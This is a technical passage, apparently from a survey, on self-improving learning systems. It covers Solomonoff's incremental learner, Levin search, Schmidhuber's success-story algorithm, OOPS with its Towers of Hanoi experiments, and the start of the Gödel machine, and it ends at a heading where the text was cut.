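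The 1956 report already suggests giving such a machine "the problem of improving itself". In a fuller version, many of the rules for making new patterns are also patterns, so the machine could improve them by the same method. Gács and Vitányi (2011) note in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* that the report also stressed two lasting ideas, training sequences and the reuse of earlier solutions. By 1979, in the notes *LevinSearch79*, Solomonoff was planning a "Thinking Machine" that would work through an ordered sequence of induction problems.

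### Search, then compress

The system took its mature form in Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986). It accepts two kinds of problem. In an inversion problem, it must find an input that makes a known program return a given output, such as a number x with x + sin x = 3, or a proof that a proof checker accepts. In an optimisation problem, it must find the best result it can within a time limit, such as the cheapest rocket that meets a specification after five years of design. A guiding distribution gives each candidate solution a probability p that depends on the problem. Levin search then tries the candidates roughly in order of t/p, where t is the time needed to generate and test a candidate.

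Solomonoff justifies this order with a gambling problem. Two bets offer the same prize, cost d₁ and d₂ dollars, and win with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The gambler stops after the first win. Starting with bet 1 costs d₁ + (1 − p₁)d₂ on average, and starting with bet 2 costs d₂ + (1 − p₂)d₁. The first order costs less exactly when p₁/d₁ is larger than p₂/d₂. The gambler should therefore start with the bet that has the higher probability of winning per dollar, and a search should likewise start with the candidate that has the highest probability of success per second.

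According to Solomonoff, if the distribution contains everything known about the problem, the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible search, or at most four times as long if the distribution may change during the search. He warns that this doesn't solve most of artificial intelligence, because someone still has to get the knowledge into the distribution.

The learner does part of that work itself, by compression. Let L₀ be the length of the code for everything learned so far, and L₁ the length of the new problem together with its solution. The update searches for a joint code shorter than L₀ + L₁, which exists if the new solution has something in common with the old ones. The learner spends about as much time on the update as it did finding the solution, which roughly doubles the total time.

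One of Solomonoff's examples is learning to read arithmetic notation. The learner receives lines such as "35, 41, +" with the answer 76, and writes programs using seven symbols: R1, R2 and R3 for the three items on the line, and Add, Sub, Mul and Div. At first each symbol has probability 1/7, so the correct program "R1, R2, Add" has probability 1/343. Suppose the learner has solved 20 such problems, five for each operation, and estimates probabilities by Laplace's rule, which adds one to every count. R1 came first in all 20 solutions, so its probability in first place is now 21/27, and R2 has the same probability in second place. Add came last in all five solutions to problems with a plus sign, so its probability in last place after a plus sign is 6/12. The program's probability is now 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.5, or about 0.30, roughly a hundred times what it was.

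### Rewriting the reference machine

Solomonoff described the update in 2010 as a change of reference machine. The best way to solve 100 induction problems would be to find one short code for all of them together, but that search takes too long. The learner therefore solves the first problem with machine M and replaces M with a machine M′ that predicts the second problem as M would after seeing the first. After the second problem, it replaces M′ with M″, and so on.

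It is easy to write down an exact M′. Let x be the data of the first problem. M′ runs M on its random input and waits for as many output bits as x has. If these bits differ from x, M′ prints nothing. If they match, M′ deletes them and passes on the rest of M's output. So M′ prints something that begins with y exactly when M prints something that begins with xy, and

P_{M′}(y) = P_M(xy)

for every non-empty string y. Gács and Vitányi write the probability that y follows x as P_M(xy)/P_M(x), which is ordinary Bayesian conditioning. The two expressions differ only by the constant P_M(x), which cancels when we turn them into a prediction. If P_M(x0) is 1/32 and P_M(x1) is 3/32, for example, both machines predict a 1 with probability 3/4.

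An ideal predictor thus gains nothing by rewriting itself. If it keeps M and remembers x, it makes the same predictions as M′ on the second problem and on every later one. Its predictions improve because of the data in x, whether x is stored in memory or written into the machine.

The exact rewrite saves no computation either. A random input passes the check with probability P_M(x), so if that is 2^(−50), only about one run in 10^15 contributes anything. Solomonoff calls the exact construction very time-consuming and relies on approximations, which replace the old data with a usable summary of the data's regularities. Only a learner with limited time benefits from the rewrite, because it can look up a regularity instead of finding it again.

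### How compression shortens the search

An update can shorten the search for a solution by naming a routine that earlier solutions used. Suppose the language has 32 equally likely instructions, so each takes 5 bits, and a 1,000-step solution consists of eight of them, five of which form a routine that appeared in several earlier solutions. The update names this routine and makes the name a new instruction with probability 1/32. The solution is now four symbols long and takes 20 bits instead of 40, so its probability rises from 2^(−40) to 2^(−20) and the search falls from about 1.1 × 10^15 steps to about 1.05 × 10^9.

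Adding the new instruction reduces the probability of each old one to 31/32 of its previous value. The solution still uses three old instructions, so finding it takes about 10% longer than the figure above. A program of eight old instructions that doesn't need the routine takes 29% longer to find. The change slows the search slightly for many programs and makes it about a million times faster for a few.

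More generally, a compression ratio of r replaces p with its r-th root. In Solomonoff's example, a solution has probability 10^(−16) and takes a microsecond to test. Finding it would take more than 300 years, but a compression ratio of 2 reduces that to under two minutes. His first choice of compressor was prediction by partial matching, which predicts each symbol of a text from the symbols just before it. One version shrank a file of Lisp programs by a factor of 6.33. Much of that came from compressing long function names, which doesn't help a search, so he guessed that the useful ratio was between 2 and 3.

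Özkural (2017), in *Gigamachine*, doubts that such compressors are practical for this purpose. He compressed a set of programs with a related method and used it to extend the text, but the resulting programs were mostly syntactically incorrect. A compressor can predict most symbols of a program well and still guide search poorly, since one misplaced bracket may make a candidate program invalid.

### Training sequences

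Compression helps only if the learner has already solved something related. For an unknown rule of about 400 bits, *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) puts the running time of plain Levin search at around 2^400 times that of the solution, which is impossible in the observable universe. A learner can find such a rule only by solving easier problems first. By 1989, designing suitable problem sequences had become the main focus of Solomonoff's research, according to *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*.

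Solomonoff called t/p the conceptual jump size of a problem. A trainer who knows one solution can compute this number in advance to estimate how long the learner will need. The number is roughly an upper limit, because the learner may find a better solution than the trainer's. To design a sequence from the top down, the trainer takes a hard problem with a known solution and splits the solution into simpler and simpler functions until only basic instructions remain. The learner then gets problems for all these functions, starting with the simplest. Solomonoff mostly worked on elementary algebra, beginning with the evaluation of expressions. He expected that the trainer would eventually lose track of the jump sizes and judge the machine by its successes and failures, as teachers judge students.

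Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* records an objection from Alex Solomonoff that a training sequence seems to teach only what the trainer already knows. To learn something new, he suggested, the system could run short searches on every piece of data available and use the few regularities it found as its training sequence. He expected this to be very slow, partly because a large body of data can be cut into pieces in so many ways. A learner trained on known solutions can still combine familiar functions into a program its trainer never thought of, which weakens the objection. But the information that shortens its search still comes from outside the learner, either from the trainer's problems or from other data.

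### Özkural's measurements

Solomonoff wrote in 1986 that "very little has been programmed". Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, built the most complete version described here and ran it on 144 processor cores. It writes programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, using a grammar in which every rule has a probability. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of the rules that generate it. After each solution, the system makes four changes to the grammar:

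- It raises the probabilities of the rules that solutions use often.
- It adds the solution as a function that later programs can call.
- It adds templates, which are pieces of the solution with some parts left blank.
- It adds any fragment that occurs at least twice in the solutions so far.

Özkural ran the system on the same six problems with and without these updates. It had to find programs for the square of a number, the sum of two numbers, a test for zero, the fourth power, and the logical functions nand and xor. In the table, "bits" is the negative base-2 logarithm of the solution's probability.

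| Problem | Seconds, no updates | Seconds, with updates | Bits, no updates | Bits, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 16.3 | 11.4 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Sum | 20.0 | 7.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Zero test | 7.6 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 16.2 |
| Fourth power | 1,759 | 6.5 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| Nand | 3,497 | 210 | 32.2 | 27.6 |
| Xor | 1,849 | 4.2 | 32.2 | 17.7 |

The whole sequence took 7,150 seconds without updates and 245 seconds with them, a 29-fold speedup for 1,293 bytes of extra memory. The speedup came from finding more probable programs, such as the one for the fourth power, which squares the square. This program takes about twice as long to run as the one the system found without updates, but it was more than 4,000 times as probable because the squaring function was already in the grammar.

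The smaller differences mean less, because the times differ by 30% even on the first problem, when the system had learned nothing and the solution had the same probability in both runs. On an easier sequence of three problems, the total gain was less than twofold, although the jump size of the last problem fell more than sevenfold.

The order of the problems also favoured the updates, since squares came before fourth powers and nand before xor. Solomonoff's main test of a training sequence was whether the system could then solve many problems outside it, and Özkural reports no such results. An earlier desktop version, described in *Gigamachine*, had only two of the four updates working. Özkural stopped its search for the factorial function after more than a day, when it had got through four of the seven examples.

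### Giving the update to the learner

The update is an optimisation problem whose goal is to find, within a time limit, the shortest code for all solutions so far. The 1986 system accepts such problems, so Solomonoff proposed that a human operator should compress the early solutions and that the learner should take over once its distribution contained enough relevant knowledge. In the abstract of his 2002 paper, he wrote that the system can "update itself as one of its regular problems" and that the entire system could eventually replace itself with a more efficient one. In 2010 he postponed this to a second phase, after the learner had mastered ordinary prediction.

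The current distribution guides the search for the next one, so the proposal involves no infinite regress. If the new distribution makes compression easier, the following update takes less time. Solomonoff also considered whether a machine could consistently improve a description of part of itself, and answered that "we need not tell the machine that this is what it is doing". The machine receives some text and a rule for scoring codes, and it can work on them without knowing where the text came from.

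That resolves the logical worry, but the score may still be misleading, as it was for Lu's self-revising learner. The score measures how well a distribution fits old solutions, but the distribution's value depends on future problems. Compression gives some protection because the code for the distribution counts towards the total length, so a distribution that merely memorises old solutions does not reduce that length.

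Özkural did not test the idea. He gave the desktop version "little chance of rewriting itself" without further development and left the second phase for future work.

### The cost of a bad rewrite

A rewrite can also lengthen the description of the true source. If the description is c bits longer on M′ than on M, the bound on the total squared error rises by (c ln 2)/2, which is only 6.9 for c = 20. In a Levin search, the same 20 bits multiply the search time by about a million. A bad rewrite therefore harms a learner with limited time much more than it harms the ideal predictor.

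If M′ can still run M's programs, c is at most the length of the instructions that make M′ do so. Solomonoff relied on this bound when he said that irrelevant instructions slow convergence but don't prevent it. A rewrite that gives a necessary instruction probability zero removes the guarantee of convergence, because no amount of data or search time can bring the instruction back.

Özkural's system uses smoothing to keep the probability of a rule from reaching zero. The new probability is 7/8 of the old one plus 1/8 of the rule's frequency in the solutions. A rule that never appears in the solutions still loses an eighth of its probability at each update. After 100 updates, its probability has fallen by a factor of about 600,000, which adds 19 bits to any program that needs the rule once.

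Mixing each new prior with the old one, instead of replacing it, offers better protection. If successive new priors receive weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the original prior keeps 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below 1/2. However many bad rewrites follow, no source needs more than one bit beyond its original description. Late rewrites start with little weight, though. The hundredth gets about 1/10,000, so it helps only on problems where it saves more than 13 bits.

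These limits on the damage assume that the learner's predictions don't affect the data. An agent that chooses actions, however, influences which data it sees. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They fixed an arbitrary computable policy and built a universal prior that gives most of its weight to worlds where any departure from this policy ends all reward forever. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never tries anything else, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief, even though the prior gives every computable world a positive probability, just as a good universal prior does.

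A neutral reference machine would give a learner something to compare its rewrites against. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to define one from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. He considered a process in which a universal machine reads random bits until it begins to emulate another, which then does the same, and so on. If the fraction of time spent at each machine converged to a fixed value, these values would rank the machines without anyone having to choose a starting point. Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines.

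The failure comes from a symmetry. Suppose a computable relabelling of output strings, such as one that swaps 0 with a string of a million coin tosses, is applied to the outputs of every machine. Any machine that could emulate another before still can, with the same instructions. A ranking based only on emulation would therefore have to give all strings the same probability, which is impossible because there are infinitely many strings. Müller found stationary distributions for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

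## Schmidhuber's learners that edit their own search

Solomonoff's learner scores an update by how well it compresses old solutions, but an update can score well and still make the next problem harder. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed two systems that guard against this. The success-story algorithm measures how fast reward comes in after each change and undoes changes that did not lead to a faster rate. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, keeps every successful program unchanged and lets later programs reuse it.

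### The success-story algorithm

In most learning systems, a fixed algorithm outside the policy decides how the policy changes. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber (1994) moved this algorithm into the policy. His agent picks each action at random, using probabilities stored in its policy. Some actions move the agent or add two numbers. Others change the stored probabilities, including the probabilities of making further changes. Learning therefore takes up time like any other action, and the agent can change how it learns. One small, fixed part of the system stores old versions of the policy and restores them when necessary.

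The agent lives only once and can't repeat an experience under identical conditions, so it has to judge each change by the one stretch of life that followed. Let R(t) be the total reward received by time t. At each evaluation the algorithm stores a tag, which records the time and the total reward so far. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, give this loop:

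1. Carry out actions chosen by the policy until an evaluation is due or the next action would change the policy.
2. If an evaluation is due, let t′ be the time of the latest tag and t″ the time of the one before it (or 0 if there is none). Check whether

   (R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″).

If so, store a tag for the current time t. If not, undo every change made since t′, delete that tag and repeat the check with the remaining tags. If none remain, store the new tag.
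3. If the next action would change the policy, copy the parts it will change onto a stack before carrying out the action.

Suppose the algorithm has stored tags for time 100, when the total reward was 10, and for time 200, when it was 40. At time 400 the total is 50 and the algorithm runs an evaluation. The agent has earned 10 in the 200 steps since time 200, a rate of 0.05, and 40 in the 300 steps since time 100, a rate of about 0.133. Since the rate from time 200 is lower, the algorithm undoes all changes made after time 200. It then compares 0.133 with the lifetime rate, 50/400 = 0.125. The rate since time 100 is higher, so the algorithm keeps the earlier changes and stores a tag for time 400.

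If t₁, t₂, …, t_V are the times of the older tags that survive an evaluation at time t, then

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

Schmidhuber and colleagues call this the success-story criterion. Each surviving tag marks the start of a period in which reward has come in faster than over any longer period that began at an earlier tag or at birth. The algorithm compares only two rates at a time, but this is enough to make the criterion hold for every surviving tag. If we plot total reward against time and join the tags with straight lines, the check succeeds exactly when the newest line is steeper than the one before it. Earlier evaluations have already ensured that the older lines get steeper from left to right. In the example, the slopes are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 before the evaluation and 0.1 and 0.133 after it.

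The guarantee covers only this history of measured accelerations, and an agent with no surviving changes satisfies it trivially. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, this is the only way to satisfy it. The algorithm doesn't guarantee that reward will keep rising, that improvement will be quick, or that the agent will ever find the best policy. Convergence proofs for learning from reward usually assume that the agent's current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, but this guarantee holds without that assumption.

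A change can also survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to its merit. In the example, reward came in three times as fast between times 100 and 200 as it had before. If no more reward arrived by time 500, the rate since time 100 and the lifetime rate would both be 0.1, and an evaluation would undo the changes from that successful period too. The cause of the drop might be a later change or a harder environment. Conversely, if the environment becomes easier, useless changes made around then will survive. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm generalises from a single experience of each change. Until the measured rates contradict it, the algorithm assumes that whatever has survived so far will remain useful.

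### Adaptive Levin search in mazes

The 1997 experiments first combined the success-story algorithm with a single, powerful learning action. Levin search looks for a program that solves the current task. An update then raises the probabilities of the instructions in that program, much as Solomonoff's guiding distribution is adjusted using solutions. At each position in the program, the probability P of the instruction used there becomes P + γ(1 − P), and the probability P of every other instruction becomes (1 − γ)P, where γ is a learning rate. With nine equally likely instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of the instruction used rises from 0.111 to 0.289, and the others fall to 0.089.

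Schmidhuber and colleagues began with plain Levin search in a maze with 952 free squares. The agent could sense only whether the square ahead, to the left or to the right was free. After about 97 million steps, the search found a program for a shortest path of 127 steps. The program goes forward to the fifth opening on the left and turns left, and does this six times. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, needed about 695,000 steps when it was given the agent's exact position. Two versions without that information failed within a billion steps, as did random search. But only Levin search could use an instruction that repeats earlier parts of a program, and its short solution depends on that instruction.

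The main test used a smaller maze with seven goals at increasing distances. The learner had to find the first four goals in each of ten rounds, then the first five in each of the next ten, and so on up to seven. Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven. The table gives the results for adaptive Levin search in thousands of steps. Some versions reset all probabilities whenever the set of goals grew, and others kept the learned probabilities.

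| Version | First round with seven goals | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reset, no undoing | 650 | 1,670 |
| Reset, with undoing | 405 | 1,050 |
| Kept, no undoing | 289 | 1,820 |
| Kept, with undoing | 230 | 873 |

Without undoing, the learner that kept its experience took longer overall than the one that repeatedly threw it away. With undoing, keeping the experience saved time. The biggest gain came on the way to the sixth goal. The learner had become so biased towards the simplest program for the fifth goal that it rarely tried anything else. When no new reward came, the success-story algorithm undid some of the updates, which made jump instructions, one of which was needed for the sixth goal, more likely again. By the end, the learner that kept its experience had 63 surviving changes with undoing, compared with 996 without it.

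The experimenters tried 95 learning rates, and these figures come from the rate that worked best for each version. Nobody would know that rate beforehand in a new environment, so it matters more that the learner with undoing solved all tasks in acceptable time at every learning rate. Without undoing, the version that kept its experience worked only at low rates.

### A policy that changes itself

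In the other main experiment of 1997, the policy controlled its own changes, which Schmidhuber and colleagues call incremental self-improvement. The policy had 50 cells, each with a probability distribution over seven numbers, which could stand for instructions or their arguments. Some instructions added, subtracted, multiplied, copied a number, or jumped back to the first cell. Another raised a chosen probability by 15 per cent, and another ended a series of such changes and set the time of the next evaluation.

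The agent had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, then the square, the fourth power and the eighth power of x + y − z. The task shifted gradually from each function to the next as the agent improved. After about 100 million trials, it computed the eighth power almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about 10^17 trials, about a billion times as many. The agent made roughly 500,000 changes to its policy and kept about 200 of them. It changed its policy much more often soon after the start than when there was little left to learn.

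Most of that billionfold speedup could come from the order of the tasks. Each function needs only one more instruction than the one before it, and an instruction with its three arguments has 7^4 = 2,401 possible forms. A fixed learner that kept its last program and tried every possible next instruction would also reach the eighth power quickly. Schmidhuber and colleagues compared the agent only with random search for the hardest function. They also write that it is difficult to tell how much the agent used self-modification to improve at self-modification.

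In another experiment, which they summarise from earlier work, two agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. The average trial length fell by a factor of 60 over 130,000 trials, and several versions of Q-learning failed on the task. This experiment is better evidence that the method works in an environment that keeps changing, since each agent had to adapt to the other.

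The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls self-modifying policies a very ambitious approach that nobody had yet scaled up to modern neural networks. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) made one of the comparisons missing in 1997. At balancing a pole on a moving cart, a neural network that changed itself learned faster than hill climbing, which tries random changes and keeps the good ones. This suggests, though only on a very small task, that the selection process favoured networks that were good at improving themselves as well as networks that already balanced the pole well.

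### OOPS and bias-optimality

A learner that can undo bad updates still needs a way to decide how large its updates should be. In adaptive Levin search, any learning rate lowers the probabilities of some programs that might be needed later, and the learner can't improve its rule for changing those probabilities. Özkural adds that adjusting probabilities can't store much information, at most the number of probabilities times the bits in each one. OOPS instead stores what it has learned mainly as code.

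Schmidhuber wanted a guarantee about how the search spends its time. Let P(p) be the probability of program p under the initial bias, and t(p) the time it takes to create, run and test p. Schmidhuber calls a search n-bias-optimal if, for any total time T, it solves within T every problem that has a solution p with

t(p) ≤ P(p) · T / n.

For n = 1, the search is called bias-optimal. If a solution has probability 1/1,000 and needs 50 steps, a bias-optimal search finds a solution within 50,000 steps, and an 8-bias-optimal search finds one within 400,000. The definition takes the bias as given, so if every solution has probability below 2^(−100), even a bias-optimal search may take impractically long.

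OOPS solves a sequence of tasks in order. For each new task:

1. It sets a time limit T.
2. It spends up to half of T on programs that begin with the latest successful program, and tests them only on the new task.
3. It spends up to half of T on programs that start afresh, and tests them on the new task and all earlier ones.
4. If it finds a solution, it freezes that program, so that nothing can alter it. Otherwise it doubles T and repeats steps 2 and 3.

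Step 2 can skip the earlier tasks because OOPS runs each program while writing it and adds an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the code and needs another. The frozen program finishes the earlier tasks without needing more instructions, so it never reaches any added to the end.

New programs can call frozen ones, or copy them into ordinary memory and edit the copy. The beginning of a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. For example, it might make multiplication ten times as likely, and OOPS would then search all continuations of that beginning with the new probabilities. The programs that OOPS tests thus partly write its search procedure. When OOPS stops testing continuations of a beginning, it restores the old probabilities along with everything else the program changed. A rewrite of the search that doesn't help therefore wastes only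 the limited time that OOPS gave to that beginning.

Schmidhuber shows in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal for the current task. If a solution has probability P and needs k steps, a bias-optimal search takes at most k/P steps and OOPS takes at most 8k/P. One factor of 2 arises because OOPS splits its time equally between two searches, and the solution may belong to only one of them. Another comes from doubling the time limit T, since the right limit is unknown in advance. The last comes from restoring memory after each test, which can take as long as the test itself. The bound ignores real hardware's overhead, but Schmidhuber expected the total slowdown on ordinary computers to stay below a factor of about 100.

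Freezing a program doesn't make any older program less likely. By contrast, in the compression example with 32 instructions, adding a new one took a small share of probability from all the others. The OOPS language has an instruction for calling an earlier solution by its number, so calls to solutions that don't exist yet already have a share of the probability. Such a call fails until OOPS has frozen a program with that number. As solutions accumulate, however, picking out the useful one generally becomes harder, partly because larger numbers take more instructions to write.

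OOPS has to restore the starting conditions after each failed program. This is possible when planning the movements of a simulated robot, but a real robot can't undo dropping a glass. The success-story algorithm doesn't need resets. OOPS also suits problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

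### The Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a very short program can generate these moves. To move n disks, it calls itself to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and calls itself again to move the n − 1 disks on top of it.

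On a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the Hanoi problem for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber therefore first trained it on an easier problem that also has a recursive solution, writing n ones followed by n twos. The first task covered all cases up to n = 1, the next up to n = 2, and so on to n = 30. The 30 Hanoi tasks followed in the same way. The step counts below are measured from the start of the whole experiment.

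| Result | Steps so far |
|---|---|
| Ones and twos up to n = 5 | 3 billion |
| General program for ones and twos | 30.7 billion |
| Hanoi with 1 disk | 30.7 billion |
| Hanoi with up to 2 disks | 260 billion |
| General program for Hanoi, found at 3 disks | 541 billion |
| Hanoi with up to 30 disks | 679 billion |

The whole run took about four days. Up to n = 5, OOPS kept extending its first program for ones and twos until the program was long and clumsy. At n = 6, starting afresh was quicker, and the new program was short, recursive and correct for every n. OOPS spent almost all of the last 138 billion steps in the table running the finished Hanoi program.

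The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of all instructions that occur in the earlier program for ones and twos. The Hanoi program doesn't call that program, which would be no use for moving disks, but it also needs three of its instructions, which define, call and finish a recursive procedure. Adding the three opening instructions lowers the probability by a factor of about 330, but makes the rest of the program about 690,000 times as likely. The whole solution has probability 9.3 × 10^(−11), about 2,000 times that of the same procedure without the opening.

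Schmidhuber estimates the speedup at about 1,000-fold, a figure he derived from the probabilities because the search without training would have taken years. He also reports that traditional planning programs usually fail above 15 disks and that another researcher's earlier learner reached five. Those systems search for sequences of moves, whereas OOPS searches for programs, which accounts for much of its advantage here.

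### How much the experimenter supplied

A sceptic can object that the experimenter had already supplied most of the solution. OOPS had 73 instructions for these tasks, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of two pegs. The instruction for defining a procedure automatically made the procedure stop at zero and otherwise count down by one, which provided the skeleton of a recursion. Schmidhuber also raised the probabilities of several useful instructions by hand, and changed some of these settings when the tasks switched to Hanoi. He chose a training problem whose solution has nearly the same form as the solution to Hanoi.

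Schmidhuber's calculations indicate how much the choice of instructions can matter. With 73 equally likely instructions, the essential part of the Hanoi program has probability 9 × 10^(−14). If the experimenter keeps only the seven instructions it needs, the probability rises to 1.2 × 10^(−6). This is a 13-million-fold increase, thousands of times the gain from training. OOPS could then solve the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without first solving easier tasks.

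Schmidhuber replies that he meant the experiment to illustrate how OOPS works, not to find the best instructions for Hanoi. The seven instructions alone would not form a universal language. The theorem also holds for any bias, so the objection doesn't affect it. This is a good defence of the theorem, but we still learn little from the experiment about tasks for which nobody knows the useful instructions.

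The order of the tasks matters for a similar reason. According to Schmidhuber, the possible speedup comes from "exploiting external information encoded within an ordered task sequence". If OOPS receives only one hard task, it does not freeze solutions to easier ones along the way, but solving a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the last task alone. Özkural describes a trade-off between built-in instructions and task sequences, in which a learner without suitable instructions has to discover them itself and needs a longer training sequence.

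The importance of the starting instructions may also explain why such systems remained small. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, points out that the older systems had to search huge spaces of low-level code or network weights. Current agents use large language models to propose changes in natural language, which leaves far fewer options worth trying. A language model is a much more informative bias than 73 instructions, but it also comes from outside the agent, mostly from text that people wrote.

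### When earlier tasks can help

Schmidhuber argues that no learner can profit from earlier tasks unless their solutions share information with the solution to the new task. Let K(y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs y, and K(y|x) the length of the shortest program that does so given x as input. If x is an old solution and y a new one, x shortens the description of y by K(y) − K(y|x) bits, apart from small correction terms. This difference measures the algorithmic information they share.

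Most pairs of solutions share almost no algorithmic information. Few strings can be compressed because there are too few short programs, and this remains true when every program receives the same string x, however long x is. Even then, fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings y has a description more than ten bits shorter than y itself. Schmidhuber and colleagues conclude that transfer from one task to another is "almost always impossible" for arbitrary tasks. This also applies to a learner that rewrites its own search, because the count covers every program that could use x.

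But the tasks people care about are far from arbitrary. Teachers set exercises with related solutions, and an engineer who wants a slightly better design usually starts from the current one. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* extends the point to whole universes and holds that learning is possible only in the few regular ones, where the past helps to compress the future. The argument therefore doesn't rule out learning in practice, but learning does depend on regularity already present in the tasks.

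Mahmud and Ray, in *Transfer Learning Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, also measure the relatedness of tasks by conditional complexity, but conclude that transfer from earlier tasks to later ones is always justified. The two conclusions are compatible. A program that receives x can ignore it, so K(y|x) exceeds K(y) by at most a constant. Even useless old solutions therefore do almost no harm when computing time is unlimited, but they can do real harm when it is limited, as they did to the adaptive Levin search that kept its experience and never undid an update.

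Shared information may also take too long to use. A large number and its prime factors share nearly all their information, because a short program can find the factors by trying every possible divisor, but that program may run for longer than the age of the universe. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore treat shared information as necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

Even a search that divides its time almost perfectly can handle only a limited jump in difficulty from one task to the next. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit of speed, might find a missing program of 200 bits within a minute if the program runs for 10^20 steps. With 300 missing bits, the same computer would need about 2^100 times as long, so someone would have to supply easier tasks in between.

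## The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm tries a change first and undoes it if reward comes in too slowly, which can be too late for an agent with only one life. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including its proof search. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula that states its own unprovability.

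### The parts of the machine

The machine runs once, for T steps. Its state s(t) is the entire content of its memory at step t, as a bit string. The hardware computes each new state from the old one and the state of the environment, Env(t), by a fixed rule F. Separate regions of memory hold the time, the latest input, the output, and the software p. At the start, p contains two programs that share the computing time. The initial policy, e, interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites.

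The machine's goal is a utility function u. In the standard case, u is the reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where t is the current time and r(t) is the reward at step t. A designer could instead choose the reward in the worst case, or the reward per unit of time. Computing time counts automatically, because a step spent searching for proofs is a step not spent earning reward.

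The proof searcher reasons from axioms that are also part of p:

- Hardware axioms describe the rule F. One might state that the instruction pointer increases by one after each step unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of each input, such as three points whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms express what the designer assumes about the outside world. They can be as weak as "the inputs follow some computable probability distribution" or as strong as a complete description.
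- Initial-state axioms give the text of p at the first step. This text includes the axioms themselves, which causes no infinite regress because a program can reconstruct its own text from a template.
- Utility axioms define u.

The remaining axioms are the usual ones of arithmetic and probability. The searcher builds proofs by running short programs called proof techniques. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot insert an invalid step. It can also turn an observation into a theorem. For example, it may read four bits of memory and add the line "at step 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". The instruction that does this has no effect if reading the bits might change them. Such theorems let the machine use its inputs in proofs and find out what a program outputs by running it.

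### The target theorem

A proof technique can also write a program called switchprog, which carries out a proposed rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only if it has a proof whose last line is a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at time t₁, switchprog takes control and may overwrite all of p; otherwise, p keeps running and looking for other rewrites. The target theorem therefore states that making this rewrite at t₁ has higher utility than continuing to search. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t₁ has already passed when the check finishes, the machine drops the proposal and keeps searching.

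Suppose a machine works in rounds of 1,000 steps. Its policy spends 600 steps on a task worth one point, and its proof searcher uses the other 400. A proof technique now writes a switchprog that installs a searcher twice as fast, which does the same work in 200 steps. Installing it takes 5,000 steps, and the machine has a billion steps left to live. Suppose also that a task is worth the same whenever the machine finishes it, and that any later rewrite works equally well with either searcher. A proof of the target theorem could then go as follows:

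1. By the hardware axioms and the text of p, the new searcher gives the same results as the old one in half the time, so a round takes 800 steps.
2. If no other rewrite ever turns up, the machine finishes 1,000,000 more tasks without the switch and about 1,250,000 with it.
3. Anything the old searcher would find after n rounds takes it 1,000n steps. With the switch, the machine finds the same thing after 5,000 + 800n steps, which is sooner if n is more than 25.
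4. The old searcher will find nothing useful in the next 25 rounds, because the techniques it is about to test all run for longer than that.

Step 4 is necessary because the switch would delay any excellent rewrite that the old searcher was about to find. If that rewrite were one round away, the delay would be 4,800 steps. In other cases, the proof might instead show that any such loss is smaller than the gain. Schmidhuber expects proofs of this kind to be easy when the machine has a long time left to run, because the machine only has to establish which utility is higher, without calculating either one.

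### Global optimality

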